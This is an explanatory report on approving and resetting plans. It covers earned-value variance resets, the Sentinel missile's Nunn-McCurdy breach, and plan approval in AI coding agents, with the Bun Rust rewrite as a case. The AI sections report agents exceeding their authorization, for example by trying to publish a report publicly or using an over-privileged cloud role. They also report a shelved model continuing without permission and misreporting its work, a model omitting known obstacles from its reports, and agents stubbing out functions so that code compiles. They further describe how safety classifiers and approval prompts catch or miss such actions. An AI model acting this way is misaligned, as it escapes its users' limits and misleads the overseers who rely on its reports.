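Removing both variances raises the earned value by $15 million even though the team has done no more work. The battery manager could not do this to hide an overrun on assembly, because the rules limit retroactive changes. A single point adjustment is an exception to those rules. The customer should approve it, and the removed amounts stay on record.

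Removing only the schedule variance lets managers reschedule unfinished work while keeping the record of past overspending. But the above-target budget is then only $25 million, $15 million less than the expected overrun. The 2012 guide still treats the difference between the total allocated budget and the contract budget base as the official overrun, whichever method the contractor uses. To see the full $40 million, a reader has to compare the estimate at completion with the contract budget base.

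The contractor can also keep all its variances, remove only the cost variance, or reset one part of the contract, such as the work of a single subcontractor. The last option makes sense if only that subcontractor's budget has become unrealistic.

### Reading the figures after a reset

Suppose the contractor removes both variances, and in the next three months the team earns $20 million and spends $22 million. The cost variance since the reset is −$2 million. In the older monthly report, separate columns still show the −$15 million that the reset removed, and a line at the bottom adds the two:

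total contract variance = −$2 million + (−$15 million) = −$17 million

The cumulative cost performance index is more misleading. It is 136/138, or 0.99, because the reset made two years of earned value equal to actual cost. The index since the reset is 20/22, or 0.91. The remaining $100 million of budgeted work would cost about $110 million at the recent rate but only $101 million at the cumulative one. The guide therefore tells analysts to subtract the totals as of the reset before calculating the index.

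A newer data format, available for Pentagon solicitations since March 2020, can make the total variance wrong as well. In the older report, the contractor enters the variance it removed, here −$15 million. The newer format requires the amount that it added to the old variance to reach the new one, which is +$15 million. Either convention works if everyone uses it consistently, but Bembers warns that software still calculates the total in the old way:

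−$2 million + $15 million = +$13 million

A contract that has overspent by $17 million would then appear to be $13 million under budget. Reversing the adjustment's sign corrects the error. Until the software changes, a favorable total on a contract with an above-target budget is a good reason to check the signs.

The newer format also makes the adjustments harder to trace, because contractors can report performance for each work package but the adjustments only for whole control accounts.

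### How often a contract is reset

Under the 2012 guide, a contract should ideally go through formal reprogramming no more than once. A realistic estimate should make a second reset unnecessary, though the department accepts that very long contracts may need one. It regards annual resets as a sign of poor discipline and of attempts to hide performance from decision-makers.

Repeated resets are common enough that reporting advice covers them. Bembers tells contractors with several resets to track and discuss each one separately. GAO suggests two likely causes, a poorly understood scope and managers who cannot make realistic estimates, and advises investigating them before approving another budget.

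GAO's example is the Airborne Laser, an aircraft-mounted laser for destroying ballistic missiles. The main development contract, awarded in 1996, was restructured and rebaselined several times. By 2003, its cost had risen from about $1 billion to about $2 billion. In fiscal year 2003 alone, completed work cost about $242 million more than expected, and the contractor failed to finish another $28 million of planned work.

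In July 2003, the contractor estimated that the contract would cost about $2.1 billion. GAO projected from that year's performance that the cost would exceed this estimate by $431 million to $943 million, for a total of roughly $2.5 billion to $3 billion. Extra staff and shifts had not stopped unfinished work from piling up. After several new baselines, the program still lacked a reliable forecast of its final cost.

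The case is weaker evidence about any single reset, because GAO does not give figures from immediately before and after one, and "rebaseline" can also mean internal replanning within the contract's limits. The contract would probably have been expensive under any baseline, since some requirements changed and the laser and its optics were difficult to manufacture. But a larger budget clearly did not solve these problems, and the 2012 guide warns that a reset will not by itself prevent cost growth or improve planning.

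### Whether a reset hides failure

Critics of resets have a good case, because a reset temporarily gives a manager with a poor record a clean one. In the example, it immediately removes $15 million of overspending from the main variance figures and returns the cost performance index to 1.00. GAO acknowledges that single point adjustments mask true performance and that new trends may take several months to emerge.

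An over-target baseline does not change the contract's target cost, dates or fee, so a customer can still see the overrun at any time by comparing the forecast with the original target. People who receive only a summary are the most likely to be misled, and they may include the senior officials who decide whether to continue the program.

Managers can also measure new problems without a reset. This is simple when every control account needs the same increase. If each needed 20 percent more money, managers could treat an index of 0.83 as normal. Shortfalls are rarely that even, however. The power system might need 60 percent more and the satellite's frame only 2 percent more, which would make their normal indexes about 0.63 and 0.98. Managers would then need a separate figure for each account, which would amount to a second set of budgets. The case for a reset is therefore strongest when the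 shortage is large and uneven.

The contractor can set new budgets but keep the old cost variance, removing only the schedule variance, as in the last column of the earlier table. Analysts can calculate the index from the date of the reset. For schedules, Bembers recommends keeping the original baseline dates in separate fields. Keeping this history seems a better default than removing everything, because the customer gets a usable plan and can still see how the contract reached this point.

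The customer also needs to check the new estimate carefully, because it comes largely from the people whose last plan failed. If the remaining work will cost $120 million and the contractor obtains a budget of $140 million, the team will have a cost performance index of 1.17 without becoming more efficient. If the budget is too small, the contractor will soon need another reset. A contractor that spends most of the new $5 million reserve in the first few months has probably underestimated the work.

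Annunziato says recent resets had "varying degrees of success". Neither GAO nor the 2012 guide cites data on how contracts performed afterward, and a higher cost performance index would not prove that a reset had worked, since the new budgets are easier to meet. It would be fairer to test whether forecasts of the remaining cost became more accurate, because forecasts of the total cost would tend to improve anyway as less work remained. This happened in the Landmark Graphics projects.

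## The Sentinel missile and the re-approval of a whole program

An over-target baseline gives a contract a new budget but does not settle whether the program is still worth its cost. When costs on the largest US weapons programs grow far enough, the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the secretary of defense to either end the program or justify it to Congress. The Air Force's Sentinel, an intercontinental ballistic missile meant to replace the Minuteman III, reached that threshold in January 2024 and still had no new baseline in the fall of 2026.

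### How the law measures cost growth

The law applies to cost per unit, such as the cost of one missile. One measure, program acquisition unit cost, divides the money for development, procurement and related construction by the number of units. The other, procurement unit cost, leaves out development and construction. Growth in either can cause a breach. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives the thresholds:

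| Breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

Reaching either figure in a table row is enough for a breach. The comparison with the original baseline matters because the Pentagon can revise the current one. Suppose a satellite program starts with a baseline of $500 million per satellite and later raises it to $620 million. If the cost then reaches $760 million, it is 23 percent above the current baseline but 52 percent above the original, so the breach is critical. If the law used only the current baseline, a program could avoid a critical breach indefinitely by revising its baseline whenever growth approached 25 percent.

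Unit cost can also rise when total spending falls. If the Pentagon plans to spend $1 billion developing a satellite and $4 billion building ten of them, each costs $500 million. If it buys only five, for $2 billion, the development cost stays the same and each satellite costs $600 million. The program now costs $2 billion less in total, but the 20 percent rise in unit cost is a significant breach. According to the Congressional Research Service, cuts in quantity directly caused some of the breaches between 2012 and 2021.

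Each military service's acquisition executive reviews these costs every quarter. If the review finds a breach, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 45 days after the end of the quarter. A program office that expects a breach between quarterly reports must tell the executive immediately.

### What a critical breach requires

A significant breach requires only a report. After a critical breach, the secretary must find the causes and estimate what the program would cost with its current requirements, what it would cost with reduced ones, and roughly what an alternative would cost. The secretary must also assess which other programs would lose money. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the secretary then has to terminate the program unless Congress receives a written certification within 60 days of the date when the program's updated cost report is due. The certification must state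 that:

- the program is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would meet the military requirement acceptably;
- the Pentagon's director of cost assessment considers the new unit cost estimates reasonable;
- the program is a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its management can control unit costs from now on.

None of the five criteria covers whether the cost growth was avoidable. A badly managed program can qualify if the military still needs the weapon and the Pentagon has improved the management.

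The Pentagon must restructure a certified program to address the causes of the cost growth, and withdraw the program's most recent milestone approval. A milestone approval lets a program enter its next phase. Until the program gets a new approval, the Pentagon generally cannot sign new contracts for it or extend the scope of existing ones. The official who approves milestones can allow exceptions to avoid wasting resources during the restructuring.

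The law also lets that official waive the withdrawal and the new approval in some cases, after making a written finding based on the cost and cause analyses. In 2011, GAO reported that the Pentagon planned to ask Congress for lighter requirements for breaches caused mainly by a change in quantity unrelated to poor performance.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, does not seem to have removed this process, though it changed a good deal around it. PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, a copy of the main section updated in April 2026, still includes the reassessment and the presumption of termination. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes a shift to managing acquisitions in portfolios, and Holland & Knight (2025) report that one section of the act amends or repeals 86 provisions of earlier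 defense acts. Smaller changes elsewhere in the law are possible.

### Sentinel's breach

In September 2020, the Pentagon gave Sentinel Milestone B approval, which starts full development. Besides developing the missile, the program has to replace over 600 facilities across five states, including 450 silos and the underground launch control centers.

| Estimate | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Original | $77.7 billion |
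| At the time of the breach, without restructuring | About $160 billion |
| After restructuring, as estimated in July 2024 | $140.9 billion |

According to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026), the restructured program would cost 81 percent more than the original estimate, well above both critical thresholds. If the number of missiles stays at the 659 now planned, each would cost about $214 million instead of $118 million, including its share of the facilities.

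In July 2024 the Pentagon certified the program as too important to national security to cancel. It withdrew the 2020 approval and the baselines that went with it, and ordered the Air Force to restructure the program and control its costs.

Work continued in the meantime, and by September 2026 Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, had assembled a full missile at a test site in California and completed a critical design review of it. The withdrawal of approval therefore interrupted Sentinel much less than a PRINCE2 board's refusal to authorize the next stage would have.

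### The restructured program in 2026

In spring 2025 the Air Force gave up its plan to reuse the Minuteman silos and decided to build 450 new ones. It expected to put most of them on land it already owned, but *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that up to 120 may need new land. The Air Force had finished its environmental review in 2023, when it still hoped to reuse much of the old infrastructure, and it began a supplementary review in October 2026.

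GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that the Air Force was still designing the silos and launch control centers, and that cost and schedule estimates would keep changing until those designs matured. It was unclear whether the estimates from the 2024 review were reliable. The program considered only four of its 15 critical technologies mature and had written about 18 percent of its software. The missile is the most advanced part of the program, but some of its components had also had problems in ground tests.

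The planned date of Sentinel's first flight has moved earlier, but "first flight" now refers to a different test. In February 2026, GAO gave the planned date as March 2028, about four years later than first estimated. The Air Force now plans to launch the missile in 2027 from a pad above ground. The first launch from a silo, which the program used to call its first flight, has moved to the third quarter of fiscal 2030 (April to June 2030). Testing the missile early is a sensible way to learn about it, but a pad launch provides little information about the silo.

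General Dale White, who oversees the program, was more optimistic about the facilities in September. According to Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*, he said that the size of the launch control complexes had involved "a lot of unknowns" but that most of the design was now settled. Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer* reported that he told senators in the spring that the cost estimate would be complete by summer. But in September, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new figures were not yet ready.

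The Air Force was aiming for a new Milestone B in December 2026. According to the Russian news agency Interfax (*ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*), Northrop Grumman announced on December 2 that the Air Force had approved flight tests for 2027. Interfax did not mention a new milestone approval.

Once the Pentagon approves a new baseline, only a comparison with the original $77.7 billion will show how much Sentinel has grown.

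### Did coarse planning contribute?

The public findings make this likely. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) names three deficiencies that led to the breach and still needed correcting: the lack of an integrated master schedule, immature software tools and processes, and an unfinished launch facility design. Officials also blame the infrastructure more than the missile. GAO's detailed April 2025 review of the causes is restricted, and the public documents do not break down the cost increase by cause.

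The rest is inference. The total budget the Pentagon approved in 2020 included hundreds of facilities whose designs were unfinished, much as a contractor puts a budget on a planning package. That is normal in rolling-wave planning and does not by itself make a budget too low. The more serious mistake was probably assuming, without enough testing, that much of the Minuteman infrastructure could be reused. Later analysis found much of it too old or too expensive to upgrade.

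The assumption was dangerous because any error in the cost of one silo would be repeated across 450. If each new silo cost $40 million more than refurbishing an old one (an invented figure), the total difference would be $18 billion. The program could have left the construction schedule for the 300th silo vague for years, but it needed a reliable cost for one silo before multiplying it by 450. Surveying a sample and refurbishing one or two might have provided it. The program is now building a full-scale silo prototype and testing its construction methods for fiber-optic cable.

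A 2017 RAND study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that Air Force programs with extreme cost growth had typically received Milestone B approval too early. Sentinel seems to fit this pattern, but a finished design in 2020 would have revealed much of the cost rather than removed it. The overrun would have been smaller mainly because the original estimate would have been higher. The Pentagon would still have benefited, because it could have compared Sentinel with the alternatives before spending four years on it.

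### Who approves a change

Sentinel completes a ladder of authority that begins with the manager of a single control account:

| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Dividing a planning package into tasks | Control account manager proposes, contractor's program manager approves |
| Using management reserve for unforeseen work | Contractor's program manager |
| Adding work to the contract | Government customer |
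| Replanning beyond the contract's budget or dates | Government customer, at the contractor's request |
| Significant unit cost growth | The service manages it, and the Pentagon notifies Congress |
| Critical unit cost growth | Secretary of defense certifies or terminates |
| Approval to resume full development | Milestone authority, usually an under secretary for the largest programs |
| Money for the program | Congress |

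A small change normally stays at a low level because it doesn't change the totals above it. Higher levels become involved when a change exceeds a limit they set.

The measures differ from level to level, though, so a problem does not always pass through the levels in order. A $40 million overrun on one contract would need the customer's approval for a new baseline, but it would raise the total cost of a $5 billion program by less than 1 percent. The Pentagon can also cause a breach by buying fewer satellites, even if every contractor is on budget.

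Congress does not vote on the secretary's certification. It can hold hearings, attach conditions or refuse the money, but the program continues unless Congress acts.

The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) explains that White's position, created in August 2025, gives one official, who reports to the deputy secretary, authority over Sentinel decisions that used to pass through several organizations in turn. This should help when a change to the silo affects the missile, the construction and the land at once. But fewer people now have to agree before the plan changes, so the independent cost estimate that usually precedes Milestone B is more important.

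### Does the law deter cost growth?

Critics argue that certification is close to automatic. *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, a 2025 fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, objects that the secretary can reinstate a program no matter how large its overruns. The Pentagon is also judging a program that it approved and wants.

The Pentagon cancelled the Navy Area missile defense program in 2001 and the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008 after declining to certify them. The Congressional Research Service counts 12 critical and 12 significant breaches in the ten years from 2012, but does not say how many of the critical ones led to cancellation.

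A low rate would not prove that the reviews were a formality. As in the late stages of a PRINCE2 project, the money already spent cannot be recovered, and finishing may be the best choice left. GAO found in 2011 that nearly 40 percent of breaches came after the decision to start production, when there are fewer ways to restructure a program. The Congressional Research Service puts the share in the production phase at more than half for 2012 to 2021. These figures support another complaint, reported in the Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016), that Congress often learns of a breach too late to do much about it.

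The main evidence for deterrence is that breaches have become less common. They averaged about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year in the ten years from 2012. Congress strengthened the law in 2009, near the end of the first period. GAO also describes a "trip wire" process in which the Joint Staff examines growing costs so that a program can respond before things get worse. Managers would have less reason to respond early if a breach had no consequences.

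But the count could have fallen for other reasons. Program managers can take steps to avoid reporting a breach, and a program that starts with a generous baseline is less likely to exceed it. Some large programs now use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route to prototypes and early production that may not be subject to the law. GAO's 2026 assessment covers 23 such programs, with planned spending of at least $49 billion.

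The law is easier to defend as a way to force a new plan than as a way to stop a program. Sentinel's breach led the Air Force to reconsider the program's silos, requirements and tests, and the 2024 estimate for the restructured program was about $19 billion less than the program had been on course to cost. Whether that saving is real depends on the new cost estimate and on facilities the Air Force has not finished designing.

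## How AI agents submit plans for approval, and what studies of it found

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or filling in web forms. Several agents can write a plan and wait for the user's approval before acting. This resembles the approval of a stage plan in PRINCE2, but the approver is often one person, the work may take only minutes or hours, and the agent that wrote the plan also carries it out.

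Suppose a programmer working on the city council's repairs system asks a coding agent to let tenants attach photographs to their repair requests. The agent might propose four steps: change the database so it can hold photographs, build an upload page, show the photographs to housing staff, and test the result.

### Planning before editing code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a "plan mode" in which it reads files, runs commands to explore the code and writes a plan, according to the product's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. The agent cannot edit the code until the user approves the plan, unless the user started the session in a way that allows skipping all permission checks. The plan is ordinary text, and the user can rewrite any part of it in a text editor.

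The user then has three main choices:

- Approve the plan and continue in auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.
- Approve the plan and review each edit individually.
- Reject the plan and tell the agent what to change.

A user who chooses auto mode accepts the plan and also gives up most later chances to object. In auto mode the agent can edit files and run many commands without asking. By default the classifier blocks actions such as releasing software to the public system, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending sensitive data to outsiders. Users can also write rules that make the agent ask before using particular tools. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

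Approving the plan also ends plan mode. To approve another plan before the agent makes more edits, the user switches back to plan mode or requests it in the next prompt. xAI's coding agent can start planning by itself when a task looks ambiguous, according to the company's *Plan Mode* documentation. xAI advises users to skip planning for obvious bug fixes and other changes with one clear approach.

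### Magentic-UI's steps and safeguards

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft Research that browses the web, writes code and handles files. It plans a task as a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the specialized agent that will do it. In a plan to make a spreadsheet of recent research papers, for example, a web-browsing agent finds the papers and a coding agent creates the file.

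The user can edit the steps directly, describe changes in a message or ask for a new plan. Work starts only when the user accepts the plan. A coordinating agent then checks repeatedly whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan no longer works, the coordinator writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

Magentic-UI also asks for approval of some individual actions. Its developers sort actions by whether the user could undo them. The system always asks before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling a page. Clicking a button could be harmless or complete a purchase, so a language model decides whether to ask. The user can also restrict the agent to a list of websites and approve any exceptions.

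### One approval for the whole plan

Neither Claude Code nor Magentic-UI routinely leaves later work coarse and returns for approval as it adds detail:

| | Claude Code | Magentic-UI |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the plan | Text | Steps with a title, details and an assigned agent |
| What the user can edit | All of it | All the steps, directly or by message |
| Actions after approval | Reviewed by the classifier or by the user, as the user chose | Automatic, except for actions that may be irreversible |
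| When the user approves another plan | After returning to plan mode | When the system replans, or when a follow-up request needs new actions |
| Later work left coarse for a later approval | No | No |

Magentic-UI's replanning comes closest to rolling-wave planning, but it replans when the old plan runs into trouble, not when the next block of work approaches. A Claude Code user could imitate rolling-wave planning by asking for a detailed plan of only the database change, but would have to remember to go back to plan mode for the upload page.

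Developers have little reason to plan short tasks in waves. In three of the four sets of test tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps and the longest had nine. Approving work in stages makes more sense for tasks that run for many hours.

Both agents add detail after the user approves a plan. A step such as "find the latest papers" becomes a series of searches and clicks that the plan did not show. Unlike a defense contractor's planning package, a step in Magentic-UI has no budget or dates, so the user cannot tell from the plan whether the step is taking too long.

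An approved plan can fail in several ways, and the photograph feature shows why they need different remedies:

- **The user approves a bad plan.** The plan does not limit who can see the photographs, and the programmer doesn't notice.
- **The agent carries out a good plan badly.** The plan attaches each photograph to its own repair request, but the agent attaches them all to the tenant's oldest one.
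- **The agent goes beyond the plan.** The council's storage rejects the photographs, so the agent puts them on a public website that nobody had mentioned.

Reading the plan more carefully could reveal the missing limit on access. It would not prevent the wrong attachments or the public website.

### When users trust a bad plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving users improves an agent's work and helps them judge when to trust the agent. The researchers analyzed results from 248 people recruited online, each of whom did six everyday tasks with an assistant in a simulated environment. One group could edit the assistant's plan, one could approve or correct each action, one could do both, and one could do neither. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model far weaker than those of 2026.

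The researchers chose three tasks for which the assistant's original plan was flawed and three for which it was correct. The table gives the percentage of users in each group whose task ended with the right result:

| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Checked actions only | Edited plan only | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
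| Repair appointment | Flawed | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarm setting | Correct | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Flight booking | Correct | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Trip planning | Correct | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The differences between the averages were not statistically significant. In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it never made the second. Everyone who had to use the original plan failed, yet 80 to 89 percent of them had trusted it. People who could edit the plan only had to split the step, and a tutorial had shown them how, but few succeeded.

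Editing also damaged good plans. The alarm plan started with the top quality score of 5, and its average fell to 4.3 among people who could edit it but not check the actions. Their success rate was 75 percent, compared with 95 percent for people who could do neither. Editing plans and checking actions both took more effort and left users less confident.

On average, users correctly judged whether to trust a plan about half the time, and being able to edit the plan did not improve their judgment. The researchers counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, which is sometimes too strict. The credit card plan was flawed but gave the right result for at least 72 percent of the people who couldn't edit it, so it was reasonable to expect it to work. The currency plan is stronger evidence of misplaced trust because it failed every time.

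Participants earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result, and no real money was at stake in the tasks. People moving their own savings would probably check more carefully. Newer models should also make fewer of these mistakes, but users might then get less practice at spotting them.

### How often users approve

Programmers seem to read plans more critically than other requests for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its requests to take individual actions. Users therefore approve at most 61 percent of plans unchanged, and probably fewer, since some edit a plan before accepting it.

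The rejection rate does not measure how well users detect bad plans, because a programmer may reject a sound plan out of personal preference or approve a faulty one. To measure detection, researchers would have to put known errors into some plans and count how many of those errors users noticed.

In an Anthropic study of approvals for individual commands, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

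Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve constantly stop paying close attention. A plan needs fewer approvals than a long series of commands, which may be one reason users reject plans more often than commands. Asking for approval of many small plans could cause the same fatigue.

Many users also avoid the requests by using full automatic approval. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* summarizes an earlier Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions used this setting about 20 percent of the time, and people with 750 sessions used it more than 40 percent of the time. Anthropic attributed the increase to gradually growing trust. Manual approval was the default, however, so some of the increase may come from people learning to change their settings, according to a passage from the study reproduced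 in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. That month Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so automatic approval will become more common even among people who never choose it.

These figures come from the company that sells the agent, which used them to justify the new default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than programmers on their own systems. But they refused only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, so real users could be several times more careful and still approve many of them.

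### When a good plan is carried out badly

In He and colleagues' experiment, the assistant had a high-quality plan in 717 cases and still produced the wrong result in 235 of them, about a third. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right type of action but got a detail wrong, such as a date. In nearly all the others, it could not produce a valid action.

Most of the failures probably came from one task, trip planning. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, the success rates in the table imply about 126 failures on the three tasks with correct plans, about 108 of them in trip planning. The assistant often picked an itinerary that did not match the user's request. The experiment shows that a correct plan does not guarantee a good result, but the overall failure rate depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

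Letting people check each action raised the share who got the trip right from about 5 percent to about 22 percent. Most still missed the error, even though the assistant showed them the itinerary before going ahead.

Participants could not revise the plan after the work began. Someone who noticed the missing currency transaction could correct the current action but not add another step. Gaole He and colleagues suggest showing the expected action beside each step during planning, so that users can see what their edits will do.

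Magentic-UI lets users change the plan and intervene during the work. To estimate how much this helps, Mozannar and colleagues used 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may require web searches, files and code. They replaced the human user with a language model that could comment on the plan and answer requests for help:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Magentic-UI alone | 30.3% |
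| With a more capable model as the user | 42.6% |
| With an equally capable model that had extra information about each task | 51.9% |

Magentic-UI asked the better-informed simulated user for help in only 10 percent of tasks, so a small amount of advice may be valuable. However, in 18 percent of tasks Magentic-UI produced no final answer and the simulated user supplied one. The simulated user had a human-written solution plan that often contained the answer. These supplied answers could account for much of the 21.6-percentage-point improvement, and the experiment does not show how much came from reviewing the plan.

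The researchers also watched 12 people use the system for an hour to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium prices. Participants often edited the plan to reflect their preferences before the agent started, and ten changed it while the agent was working, though the agent did not always follow the change. Three thought it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after requesting the change themselves. Treating the request as approval might have satisfied them.

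One participant saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust the result anyway. The session was too small to show how common this is, but it shows that a user can notice a mistake and not correct it.

### When the agent goes beyond the plan

Putting tenants' photographs on a public website resembles an incident inside Anthropic, in which an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. In another case, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. These actions served the user's goal, but the user had not authorized them.

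Unlike ordinary scope creep, this may add nothing to what the agent delivers. The programmer would still get the photograph feature, but the agent would have built it in a way the programmer never approved. A plan can reduce the risk by listing what the agent may not do, such as sending data outside the council's systems.

The two agents' automatic checks can miss actions that depart from the approved plan. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that go beyond the user's request, which can be much broader than the plan. If the programmer had asked the agent to "improve the repairs page", redesigning the whole page would fit the request even if the plan mentioned only photographs. Magentic-UI's safeguard checks for actions that the user cannot undo, so a reversible action could pass even if it was not in the plan.

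Human approval of each action does not reliably keep an agent within its limits either. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found that 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This was not a controlled comparison, because users chose their own modes and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

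The underlying model's behavior also matters. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a new test of whether models exceed their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did so in the test.

Later that month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, and confirmed the decision on September 28 (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, and tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also did not always report accurately what it had done.

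The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" but had improved on "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that OpenAI finds it hard to make a model persist through obstacles without exceeding its permissions. For example, if the council's storage rejects a photograph, a persistent agent looks for another way to save it, and the quickest may be one the programmer would have refused.

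The news reports do not include failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can compare it directly with its predecessor's perfect score on the September test. They also describe limits on the model's authority only in general, and it is unclear from them whether the tests involved approved plans. Still, the decision shows that a newer model can be better at finishing tasks and worse at staying within limits. A company that relies on plan approval should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

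OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's newsletter *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. If the programmer relied on such a report, they might approve further work on the photograph feature without knowing that the council's storage had rejected half the files.

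## Approving a long AI task in stages

An agent might need an hour to add photographs to the council's repairs system. But in May 2026, AI agents spent 11 days translating the software toolkit Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Developers use Bun to run, test and package JavaScript programs. Bun had a long history of memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler can detect before a program runs.

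Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the agents alone. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) counts 535,496 lines in the original code, excluding comments, and estimates that three engineers who knew it would have needed about a year for the rewrite. He ran about 50 workflows in Claude Code. In a typical one, some agents did a piece of work, others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner, so his account also advertises his employer's model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.

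### How Sumner divided the work

Sumner limited the goal to a Rust version that kept the design and behavior of the Zig version, and any tidying could wait until after the release. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Two reviewing agents checked a second document, on how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory, and Sumner read both documents himself.

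He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two compared it with the original and the guide, and a fourth made corrections. He started on the rest only after this trial, with up to 64 agents working at once.

| Phase | Required result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Translation rules and three trial files | 3 hours of discussion, plus the trial |
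| Translation | All 1,448 files in Rust | About 2 days |
| Compilation | About 16,000 compiler errors fixed | About 12 hours |
| Local tests | Tests running and passing on one machine | About 2 days |
| Full tests | Every test passing on six platforms | About 6 days |

The times for the middle three phases come from a newsletter article by Gergely, *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

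The later phases resembled planning packages. Sumner knew from the start that the code had to compile, but nobody could have listed the 16,000 errors before the agents wrote the code.

### Checks and changes of plan

The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled but would have released memory while another part of the program was still using it.

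The main check on the finished port was Bun's existing test suite, which works with either version because it is written in a third language. It contains about 60,000 tests on one version of Linux. When they all passed, Sumner confirmed that the system was actually running every test, tried some commands himself, and merged the port into Bun's main code on May 14.

He had to change the plan several times along the way:

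- Two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a folder began to set aside or discard each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four copies of the code.
- The new code had modules that depended on each other in circles, so it could not compile. He added one workflow to decide where the code should go and another to move it.
- When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

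The first two changes altered only the method, much like a contractor's internal replanning. The empty functions would have changed the result, because Sumner would have had to accept a program with missing parts.

In one case, an agent gave a storage block a temporary size of 64 instead of the original 2,048 and left a comment that the real value would come in "Phase B". The comment was like a planning package that no manager was responsible for converting, and nobody corrected the size before the merge. This limited Bun to about 270,000 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, too few for some real projects.

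### Whether the tests were enough

By July, Sumner had counted 19 bugs that the port had introduced, all since fixed, and 128 older bugs that it had removed. Anthropic had been using the Rust version in Claude Code since June 17. Willison (2026) checked this by searching his own copy of Claude Code, where he found the names of 563 Rust files.

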